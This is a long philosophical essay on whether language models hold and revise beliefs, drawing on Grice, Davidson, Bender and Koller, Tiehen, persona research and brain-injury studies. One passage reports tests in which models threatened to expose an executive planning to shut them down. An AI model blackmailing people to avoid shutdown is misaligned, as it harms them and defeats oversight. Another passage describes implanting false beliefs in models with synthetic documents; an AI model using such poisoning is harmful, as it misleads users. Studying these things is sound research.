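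The researchers then rewarded the model for using claims without citing the prompt. Its belief rate went up, though they acknowledge that training a model against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. More tellingly, when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up claims from the slot more readily than other models gave up claims that training had put into their weights. Training can therefore bring a model closer to trusting its notes as Otto does, but it hasn't made those notes equivalent to what the weights store.

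### Changing the weights

Early work on changing a model's weights focused on single sentences. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) asked what else changes when researchers alter one answer. If they change a model's answer on "A viper is a vertebrate" from false to true, the model should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". Its answers on "A viper is venomous" and "Chile is a country" should not change.

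The models the researchers tested gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Correcting one answer worked fairly well, but making several corrections in a row worked much worse. Graphs of which answers changed together showed many connections that made no sense. The researchers concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". These models had about 100 million weights, roughly one seven-hundredth as many as Llama 3.3 70B, so the finding is weak evidence about later systems.

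In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues showed how to make a more targeted change. They found that the parts of a network that matter most when it recalls a fact are mainly in the middle layers. They then changed a single table of weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also continued other passages about the tower as if it stood there.

Slocum and colleagues tested a more recent method of this kind and found that it did badly throughout. It often implanted only part of a claim, so a model might give the new baking temperature when asked but not use it in a recipe.

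The researchers had much more success with synthetic documents. A language model wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers as if a false claim were true, and the researchers trained the target model on them alongside ordinary web pages. To test how widely the claim affected the model's reasoning, they asked questions that didn't mention it. For example, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. The trained models usually reasoned from the false claim. In one case, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

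The models also kept most of the implanted claims when challenged. When the researchers told a model that it had just learned something false and asked it to say what it really believed, its answers changed only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate, the trained models often argued back with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

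Revisions were less robust when the new claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A dispositionalist can say that the model was somewhere between believing the claim and not believing it, as a person can be.

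Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the claims they had replaced as false. They did the same for claims introduced by persuasive prompts, even though the model gave up those claims under pressure, so passing this test doesn't guarantee a firm belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine truths. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be picking up something odd in the style of the invented documents.

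Training a model on a false claim can change its answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari, were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false claim became much worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Hase and colleagues' rule that unrelated answers should stay the same is therefore still hard to satisfy.

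### Whether the engineers' changes are revisions

A direct edit doesn't use the model's own mechanisms, so it isn't a revision in Helton's sense. The engineer chooses the new answer and calculates a change to the weights that will produce it, and the network doesn't evaluate whether the answer is right. If a surgeon could alter Ines's brain so that she thought the coffee pot was empty, she would have a new belief without having revised her old one.

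Training on documents is harder to classify. How firmly a model holds a claim after training depends partly on things that would matter to a sensible reader. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text, and that claims contradicting basic knowledge were less secure. Someone who read tens of thousands of apparently independent sources recommending 450°F would probably come to accept it too, and would need more persuading to accept a new law of gravity.

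The fact that engineers chose the documents doesn't rule out belief, since children form beliefs by reading textbooks that schools chose for them. A better objection is that the training program, which adjusts the weights, isn't part of the model. Developers run it and then switch it off, and the network can't restart it on its own. If a company built a system that retrained itself every night on the day's conversations, the training program would be part of that system, which could then make lasting revisions that the network alone couldn't. Those revisions would still have to track evidence rather than repetition, and the findings on this are mixed. Slocum and colleagues cite one study in which models settled conflicts in their training text by how often a claim appeared, and another in which they favoured sources that looked trustworthy.

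Even if implanting a claim was not a revision, the claim could still be a belief, provided the model could now revise it. This makes the challenge tests hard to interpret, because Slocum and colleagues treat resistance as a sign that a belief is deep, but on Helton's view a state that resisted all evidence wouldn't be a belief.

Some resistance is reasonable. A model trained on 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F has a lot of apparent evidence for it, and one person's disagreement shouldn't outweigh them all. To tell whether the model is being reasonable or is merely stuck, an experimenter could compare how it responds to repeated complaints with how it responds to records of several hundred test cakes, all burnt at 450°F and fine at 350°F. A claim that the model kept despite the complaints but gave up after seeing the records would pass Helton's test better than one it kept in both cases.

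### The weights, the instance and the thread

Chalmers asks which thing has a given quasi-belief, so that he can address what the believer is without first settling what real belief requires. In passages quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), he says a system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He admits that this definition is easy to meet, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat meets it.

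The most obvious candidate is the model itself, meaning the function that a particular set of weights defines. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises Chalmers's reasons for rejecting it. The function is an abstract mathematical object that would exist even if nobody ran it. It behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. It also never changes during a conversation, so it can't change its mind there. Retraining doesn't solve this problem because new weights define a new function, so developers who correct a model's answer about Burundi have, strictly speaking, replaced one model with another.

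The hardware is no better a candidate for the thing that does the revising, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single machine may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison of a model instance to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world keep the cart going, but it is still one cart, and a customer can add things to it and find them there later. An instance of a model is a virtual object in the same sense.

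Chalmers prefers the thread to the instance, because some products switch models in the middle of a conversation. A thread is a series of instances in which each one receives the conversation so far from the one before. Suppose a user corrects a model by saying that Burundi's capital is Gitega, and the software then passes the conversation to a different model. If the believer is the thread, it learned about Gitega and remembers it. If the believer is the instance, the first believer learned about Gitega and ended, and a second learned it from the transcript.

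Beckmann and Butlin defend the instance by pointing to what happens inside the network. Attention links each step to vectors the network has stored for earlier tokens. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such links. They carry information beyond the text itself. For example, when Anthropic's Claude had to write a second line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found that it had represented "rabbit" before it began the line.

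A new model can't use the old one's stored vectors, so it has to read the transcript and compute its own. If it takes over after "His hunger", it might work toward "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession. If a company moves the conversation to another machine running the same model, that machine may also have to recompute the vectors, but the results are almost identical.

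When the user has typed a correction, the two views usually predict the same behaviour, because the correction is in the transcript. They predict different behaviour when the first model changed in a way it never put into words. If it had become less confident in one of its answers but the transcript didn't show this, nothing would pass that doubt on to the next model.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both instances and threads as persisting minds. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks that only the transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin's point about attention is a good reply within a single run of one model, because it shows that earlier internal states directly affect later ones. It leaves open how much connection a persisting mind needs.

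### A persona as the believer

Congdon raises a different problem for Chalmers. When a user tells a chatbot to play a villain, its apparent beliefs flip at once. He argues that if a single prompt can do that, we are describing a prediction about the context rather than a psychological state.

Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between roles and personas helps to answer him. A persona, in their sense, is a stable character with its own values and traits, which a model can return to in different conversations. The helpful assistant is one, and another appears when developers train a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Roles are shallower. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that models playing historical figures keep largely the same internal representations of what is true, whereas a change of persona affects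 those representations more. An assistant that plays a villain may therefore keep its beliefs.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". Then they moved the stored vectors from its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. They describe the result as preliminary. The change in its answer was not a revision, because the model had received no new evidence about what it was.

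Beckmann and Butlin propose several views, and on one of them the believer is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. A change of persona then brings in a new believer with different beliefs, rather than making the old one revise its own. This keeps each believer consistent. The drawback is that the new believer has access from the start to everything the old one learned. They compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but he kept his memories, and most people regard him as one man who changed.

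Their other view is that the believer is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears, so millions of conversations with the assistant all involve one mind. They illustrate this with Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon* whose captors upload his mind, run many copies at once and wipe the copies' memories every evening. Each copy has the same skills, temperament and values, which makes it tempting to call them all Chanda.

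Chanda's case is like Molaison's, except that several of his days happen at once. One user might persuade the assistant that Burundi has moved its capital again while another persuades it that the move fell through. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a single mind could then believe both, in separate branches, and compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. But a person can remember her earlier view and decide which was right. The branches never merge, so this mind cannot notice the conflict or resolve it. The view also depends on personas being distinct enough to identify again, and the evidence for that is so far only partial.

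The instance is the best candidate for what responds to evidence, with the thread close behind. This fits the earlier finding that a model's credences are more coherent within one conversation than across several. It also fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that shared reasoning text explains about half the variation in the probabilities a model reports. In a healthy person, the same thing weighs new evidence and remembers the result, but in today's language models different things usually do these two jobs, as the table shows.

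| Candidate | Can it revise when a user gives it evidence? | How long does it keep the revision? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, though developers can retrain or edit them | A change made by developers carries over to every later conversation |
| An instance | Yes | Until the conversation ends or another model takes over |
| A thread | Yes | Until the conversation ends, as long as the evidence stays in the transcript |
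| A persona within one conversation | Yes, while it is active | Until the conversation ends or the persona changes |
| A persona across all conversations | Only separately in each conversation | No longer than each conversation, unless developers change the weights |
| A dialogue system that stores notes | Yes | As long as the software keeps the note and supplies it, and the model trusts it |

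## What communicative intent is, and whether belief depends on it

A dialogue system that stores notes can keep a user's correction for months without intending to tell anyone about it. Shanahan treats this lack of communicative intent separately from his argument about belief, but other critics give it a much larger role. Whether this lack counts against belief depends on what communicative intent is.

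### Meaning something by what you say

Most of this debate relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which separates two uses of the word "mean". If spots on a child's skin mean measles, then the child has measles. Unlike the spots, three rings on a bus's bell involve somebody meaning something. The conductor who rings the bell means that the bus is full, but he could be mistaken, and the bus might have empty seats.

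Suppose Tom asks Ines whether there is any coffee, and she answers, "The pot's full." On Grice's analysis, she means that the pot is full because she has three intentions:

1. She intends Tom to believe that the pot is full.
2. She intends Tom to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends his recognition to be part of his reason for believing it.

Grice adds the second and third clauses to exclude cases that the earlier ones would wrongly count as telling. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to suspect that man. But he hopes the detective won't notice this intention, so he isn't telling the detective anything. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that intention. He still isn't telling her that John is dead, because the head would convince her whatever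 she thought he intended.

Ines would be like Herod if she carried the pot over and tipped it towards Tom. But when she only speaks, Tom's belief depends on his thinking that she is informing him rather than rehearsing a line from a play.

Grice didn't think that speakers go through these steps consciously. He disclaimed any wish to fill our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences".

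### What the intention is made of

To have these intentions, Ines must already think that Tom is in the room, can hear her, understands English and might take her word for it. Grice includes part of this in his analysis, saying that a speaker assumes there is some chance that the hearer's recognition of her intention will help lead him to believe her.

The assumption can be very weak. Someone who puts a message in a bottle has no idea whether anyone will read it, but she thinks someone might. If she were certain that nobody would, she couldn't be trying to tell anyone anything by throwing it into the sea. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar example about word choice. In Britain, "boot" can refer to a car's luggage space, but in Canada it refers to footwear. A speaker in Toronto who knows this can't use "There is something in the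 boot" to tell Canadians about her car, because she has no reason to think they will understand her.

So communicative intent requires beliefs, but a system's lack of communicative intent doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

Belief also can't depend on intent so directly that every belief requires its holder to intend to inform somebody of it. Ines's intention to inform Tom about the coffee includes a belief that he is listening. Under that requirement, she would also need to intend to inform somebody that Tom is listening, which would require beliefs about that second hearer, and so on without end. Anyone who thinks belief depends on intent has to mean something less direct, such as that only creatures able to communicate can have beliefs.

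### A secret, a diary and a play

Suppose Ines's manager tells her in confidence that the office will close in March. She tells nobody, changes the subject when colleagues discuss next year's plans, and starts applying for jobs. She plainly believes that the office will close, and her belief explains why she says nothing, since without it she would have no secret to keep.

A diary is a less clear case. If Ines writes "The office is closing" in hers, she may be writing for her future self, who could count as an audience. But suppose she writes only to calm down, and burns the page that evening. She doesn't intend to change what anyone thinks, including herself, and she believes the sentence as firmly as she did before writing it.

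An actor playing a waiter holds an empty prop coffee pot and says, "The pot's full." He believes the pot is empty, and he doesn't intend the audience to believe that it has coffee in it. A spectator couldn't learn from his line what he believes about the pot.

As with the actor, if a chatbot has no communicative intent, its sentences may be a poor guide to whatever it believes, and we need other evidence. But that doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Sentences can be a poor guide even when the speaker has communicative intent, because a liar has all three of Grice's intentions and doesn't believe what he says.

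Davidson doubted that a creature that had never communicated could believe anything. Ines and the actor can both talk, so their cases don't show whether he was right.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument about language models and communicative intent is a story about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), tell it to support the claim that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. Form is whatever an observer can perceive of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke:

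$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each member of *M* pairs an expression from the set *E* with an intent from the set *I*. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

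The octopus does well with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help.

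Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but that is weak evidence against Bender and Koller's argument. The argument covers only systems trained to predict strings, and developers also train chatbots on human ratings and often on images. People have also written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only one couple's messages.

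Their conclusion is about meaning, and the story shows that belief is a separate matter. The octopus gets lonely, decides to cut the cable and pretends to be B. He must believe that there is a cable and that cutting it will stop B's messages, even though he doesn't understand any English.

Of course, an octopus has eyes and arms, and a language model has neither. To get from Bender and Koller's conclusion to a conclusion about belief, a critic needs the second premise here:

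1. A system trained only on form can't learn what words mean.
2. A system whose only contact with the world is through text can have beliefs about the world only if it understands the text.
3. So a system that is trained only on form, and has no other contact with the world, has no beliefs about it.

Bender and Koller don't argue for that second premise, and it isn't true in general. It is plausible for coconuts, since it's hard to see how the octopus could come to believe anything about coconuts from messages he can't read. But if the messages stop for eight hours every day, he could conclude that whoever sends them regularly goes quiet. He would have learned this about A and B the way a doctor learns from spots, without working out what anyone intended to say. Text can carry a lot of this kind of information, because what people write depends on what happens around them. How much of it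 a network could turn into beliefs about coconuts depends on the network, not on how meaning is defined.

### Bats, boots and ants

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a stronger conclusion than Bender and Koller. They argue that a model's outputs have no meaning at all:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions and beliefs about those words.
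2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her words would be true if "bat" referred to sports equipment. Her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using.

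They compare a model's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. A passer-by would read it as English and might picture an animal, but she would be pretending that somebody wrote it. They call what she finds "ersatz meaning", and they accept that people can learn true things by reading a model's output this way.

Even critics of language models may find the first premise too strong. Grice observed that a red traffic light means cars must stop, although it would be odd to say that anyone meant this when the light changed. He thought the meaning still depended somehow on people's intentions. A model's sentence might likewise get its meaning from the people who established how its words are used.

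Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Attention then adds information from earlier words, so the vector for "bat" after "hanging from the roof of the cave was a" differs from the one after "the cricketer picked up his". This doesn't prove that the model means anything by the word, but it removes one of their reasons for saying it can't.

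They also ask us to imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A network trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to meaning. But Sita would fail a similar test. If every signal reaching her nerves stayed the same while its causes changed, her brain would develop in the same way too. What her thoughts are about would have to depend partly on something outside her head, and the same might be true of a network.

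Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an intention is undemanding. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions or be able to describe her intention. She implicitly intends to communicate that there is a bat in the window if her thought that there is one explains what she says. Researchers could look for a comparable state in a network, one that represents a claim about the world and leads the network to state it. If researchers found one, the two would need a further reason to deny that it was an intention of this kind.

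Their argument is also of limited use against the claim that models have beliefs. They deny that models have the relevant intentions largely because they deny that models have beliefs about what words mean, so citing the missing intentions as a reason to deny beliefs would be circular.

### Praying for rain

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Tiehen denies that models can have mental states about mental states, but leaves open whether they have any beliefs or intentions.

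He starts from church records in Murcia, Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. When the town's church had held prayers for rain at some point in the preceding month, the chance of a wet day was 71% higher than when it hadn't. The economists who studied the records don't think that prayer caused the rain. In that region, long dry spells tended to end in rain, and they also led people to pray. Someone watching the church could therefore use its prayers to forecast the weather, but nobody could bring rain by praying. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where *do* marks something that a person brings about rather than observes,

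$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer}) > P(\text{rain}), \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer})) = P(\text{rain})$$

Pearl holds that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone, because the same correlations fit several causal stories. It has to start with some causal assumptions. Tiehen builds on this:

1. Standard language models learn only from correlations, so they don't understand causation.
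2. To understand minds is to have a causal theory of them, which includes claims such as that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
3. So these models don't understand what beliefs and intentions are.
4. To assert something, a speaker must intend to affect a hearer's beliefs by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.
5. So these models can't assert anything.

A church could have a chatbot send out the words "Please God, make it rain" whenever somebody mentioned a drought. Tiehen says the chatbot wouldn't be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the request and act on it.

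Even if all of this is right, a model could still believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda, though it couldn't intend to get Alice to believe it. But the argument limits what else the model could believe. Tiehen accepts that a model without causal understanding has no grasp of everyday physics either, so it couldn't believe that knocking over the pot would cause a spill.

The first step is open to doubt. Models learn from text that contains correlations between words, but much of that text describes experiments and what caused what. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from such reports. Pearl could reply that those people already understood what a cause was. But developers also train some models by having them write programs, run the programs and check whether they work. A model that changes one line and gets a different result has done more than observe. Tiehen acknowledges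 that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl, and presents his paper partly as a study of what follows if Pearl is right.

Models also do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six layers of mental states (such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe), compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen replies that a child has to infer pain she can't see, whereas a model can learn how words like "pain" and "crying" go together, because both appear in its training text. If models really understood minds, he says, they would use that understanding everywhere, by lying, pleading or making threats to get what they wanted. He finds the evidence that they do this underwhelming, but says that regular lying or threats of blackmail would impress him far more than test scores.

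Anthropic reported behaviour of roughly this kind in 2025. In simulated office tests, models from several companies learned from emails that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and they often threatened to expose him. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and the models may have been continuing a familiar story. Still, the threats fitted what the executive knew and feared, which is more like using an understanding of minds than answering test questions about them.

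### Whether an AI system can assert anything

Tiehen describes several other positions on this question. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think language models can't assert things because they can't form intentions. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest that a speaker needs only an objective, which is easier to ascribe to a machine. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a category of "proto-assertion", which resembles assertion but requires less.

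On other theories, to assert something is to express a belief, whether or not the speaker aims to change anyone's mind. Tiehen admits that his argument may not work against these theories if a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of belief. The behavior of small children suggests that this is possible, since most three-year-olds fail the standard test of understanding false beliefs but still regularly tell their parents things. If expressing a belief is enough for assertion, a model that had beliefs could assert them without any idea of an audience. Whether it could assert anything would then depend on whether it had beliefs, and not the other way round.

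We can't tell from fluent conversation whether a chatbot has such beliefs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind text that resembles human speech, much as people see faces in clouds. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that the impression may still be an illusion even if it lasts longer. This is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how a conversation feels.

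### Models of the people who wrote the text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that a model predicting text sometimes forms partial representations of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that these representations affect what the model writes much as a person's intentions affect what she writes.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some contributors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the statements that contradict each other. Each article has a single author but is not labeled with the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them. When the network was given part of an article, a probe of its internal state identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average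 for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type.

Andreas also discusses a network that other researchers trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether a reviewer was favourable and predicted with 92% accuracy whether ratings were good or bad, although the network had never seen a rating. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

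This unit has some of what an intention to praise requires under Hattiangadi and Schoubye's undemanding definition, since it represents an attitude to a product and helps to explain what the network writes. It falls well short of Grice's analysis. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network represents a reader, let alone one who will recognise that somebody is recommending the trousers. A single number for favourable or unfavourable also falls far short of understanding what an intention is, so the unit doesn't undermine Tiehen's view.

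Andreas says that the encyclopedia network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intent, because its account of the world changes from article to article. He also says that if a model learns from people who disagree, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have beliefs, only the individual writers it simulates. This fits the view that the believer, if there is one, is an instance. But simulating a believer may not be the same as being one. A novelist can keep track of what her detective believes without believing any of it. She also has beliefs of her own, whereas the encyclopedia network shows no sign of having any beyond those of the writers it simulates.

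### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) approach the question by looking at what models write. They first defend the view that models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did. They argue that even a new sentence from a model can get its meaning from people in this way, if the model takes its words from human text and reliably combines them into something intelligible.

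Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and give true facts under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, which Lederman and Mahowald think is likely, GPT-4 can't have borrowed that reference from its training text.

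The name "Marion Starlight" might get its reference from the user, who asked for a name and intended it to stand for somebody. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if a random process had produced the same request, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. They think the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for him. That explanation would also predict how the model would answer further questions about her. On an interpretationist theory, a system has the beliefs and intentions that best explain its behaviour. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

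This example is evidence, but weaker evidence than it seems. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do such tasks reliably and leave the testing to others. GPT-4's description also included the clue that Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, the commoners of France. The famous pamphlet on that subject is by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Terror by decades. So GPT-4 may have started the description without a particular person as its target, and the description may have settled on Robespierre only as it went along. A researcher could check by generating a hundred continuations from the end of the first clue. If the clues led to Robespierre nearly every time, he was probably the target from the start. If many of them led to Sieyès or Danton, there would be much less for an intention to explain.

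If a model passed this test, an interpretationist would have evidence that it has beliefs as well as intentions, because intending a name to stand for Robespierre involves taking some things to be true of him. But a model might fail the test and still have beliefs about Robespierre, just as Ines can believe that the office is closing even if she is bad at hinting at it.

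## Thought without speech or an audience

In two papers, Davidson defended his doubt that creatures that have never communicated can have beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he argued that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets another's speech. Ines's secret is no objection, because Davidson claimed that only creatures that communicate have beliefs at all, including secret ones.

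### Davidson's argument

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time, so Davidson asks which description captures what the dog thinks. He also doubts that the dog could have a belief about a tree without having many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

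Davidson admitted that this doesn't prove that belief requires language, since a dog might have plenty of other beliefs too. His main argument starts from surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. By "surprise", Davidson means more than being startled: the man realises that what he believed a moment ago was false. The argument then goes roughly like this:

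1. A creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised in this way.
2. To be surprised in this way, it must believe that an earlier belief of its own was false, so it needs the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp the difference between what it takes to be so and what is so.
4. It can grasp that difference only by communicating with others about a world they share.
5. So only creatures that communicate have beliefs.

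The fourth step is easiest to see with two people. Ines says the pot is full, and Tom, who has just looked, says it's empty. They can't both be right, so there must be a fact about the pot that doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. Davidson admitted he couldn't show that an exchange like this was the only way to arrive at the idea of such a fact, but he had no idea how else a creature could get it.

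Premises 1 and 2 together imply that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and most critics reject this step. If the dog catches the cat's scent at the maple, runs over and barks there instead, he has corrected a mistake. To do this, he needs a new thought about where the cat is, but it's much less clear that he needs a thought about his earlier thought.

Davidson replied to people who say that belief best explains what the dog does. He pointed out that someone who knew no engineering might have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and that explanation would still be wrong. This is a fair warning against attributing beliefs to everything predictable, but it shows only that the missile lacks something a believer has. The missing element could be a varied set of representations that change with the evidence, rather than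 the concept of belief.

The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that the phrase "concept of belief" is ambiguous, and that Davidson's argument fails on each interpretation she considers. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. If having the concept means being able to think explicitly about what beliefs are, it may well take language, but small children seem to believe things long before they can do this. If it means only being able to notice that something has gone wrong and adjust, then perhaps every believer has it, but dogs have it too, without language. Roskies also considers an intermediate interpretation, that having the concept means being able to attribute mental states, and rejects it based on research on children and animals.

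Diana Couto defends a more charitable reading of Davidson. She thinks it is a mistake to place him in Descartes's tradition, which treats creatures without language as mindless machines. A reader who agrees can grant a dog some kind of mental life but reserve the word "belief" for creatures that talk. The dispute is then partly about what a mental state must involve to count as a belief.

People who have lost the ability to communicate can show whether thought depends on still being able to talk, or on having somebody to talk to. They can't refute Davidson, though, because they had already learned to talk.

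### Following instructions without moving

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but never respond to speech. Doctors call this a vegetative state. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a traffic accident. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her sometimes to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Activity rose in an area that helps people plan movements when they mentioned tennis, and in areas that people use to find their way around when they mentioned the house. Her results looked the same as those of healthy volunteers.

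Sceptics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. But the activity lasted about thirty seconds, until the researchers told her to rest, and healthy volunteers didn't show it when they heard a sentence that merely mentioned tennis.

Martin Monti and colleagues went further in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010). They scanned 54 patients, and five produced the right patterns of brain activity on request. They asked one of the five, a man diagnosed as vegetative, six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his house for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer for five questions and showed no clear answer for the sixth. The researchers prompted every reply with the same word, "answer", so the prompt couldn't have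 produced one pattern for yes and another for no.

Before the scan, this man had no way to tell anyone anything, but it would be absurd to say that he only began to believe that his father was called Alexander when researchers found a way to ask him. That period is a better example of belief without communicative intent than the scan itself, when he was communicating and presumably meant to.

Such patients are fairly common. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined records of 353 adults from six centres. Staff had examined each patient at the bedside. They had also recorded the patient's brain activity, using a scanner, scalp electrodes or both, while giving instructions such as to imagine opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed a response in their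 brain activity. Those 60 included 28 of the 140 patients whose bedside diagnosis was coma or a vegetative state.

The 25% figure is rough. The centres recruited patients in different ways, and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%. The researchers also set strict thresholds to limit how often noise was mistaken for a response, so they probably missed some patients. Of the 112 patients whom staff had seen follow commands or heard speak intelligibly at the bedside, the brain tests found a response in only 43 (38%).

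A positive result is therefore good evidence that the patient understood the instruction, remembered it and kept working at it for minutes, but a negative result is weak evidence of anything, because the test misses most patients who visibly can follow instructions. Before these methods existed, doctors and families who took a patient's silence as proof that the patient was unconscious were relying on the same kind of negative result.

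### Arithmetic without grammar

The patients who answered in the scanner still understood language. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, have lost much of that understanding too. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. All three still understood many single words, but none could put together a clause. They couldn't reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man" when matching sentences to pictures.

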